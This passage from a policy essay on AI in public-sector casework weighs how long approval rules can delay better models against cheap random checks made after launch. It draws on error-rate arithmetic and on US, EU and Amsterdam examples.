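Rules that delay a better model also harm people. Suppose caseworkers make mistakes in 8% of 50,000 decisions a year and a new model would reduce this to 5%. Each year of delay then causes 1,500 extra wrong decisions, as many as the drift in the earlier example. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, complained at a conference in April 2026 that slow purchasing and security checks often leave agencies with outdated technology. The EU gave a similar reason for postponing its rules, saying that complying had become harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late.

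The burden is greatest for small public bodies. A town that makes 1,000 decisions a year would still have to check several hundred of them to detect a modest rise in errors. Towns that use the same model could share the work, although a combined error rate might hide a problem in one town.

Strict rules for AI can also push agencies towards methods that nobody monitors. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, caseworkers continued to choose whom to investigate, and they can be biased too. If a US agency replaced a statistical model with a checklist written by officials, the memo would no longer apply, even if the checklist made more mistakes.

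These are good arguments against long approval procedures, but weaker ones against checking a model once it is running. A hundred random checks a month would not delay a launch, because they begin after it, and a regulator could offer faster approval to agencies that commit to them. The US rules are more detailed about the period before launch. They require tests, a written impact assessment and an independent internal review before an agency uses a high-impact model, then let the agency decide how often to check it afterwards.
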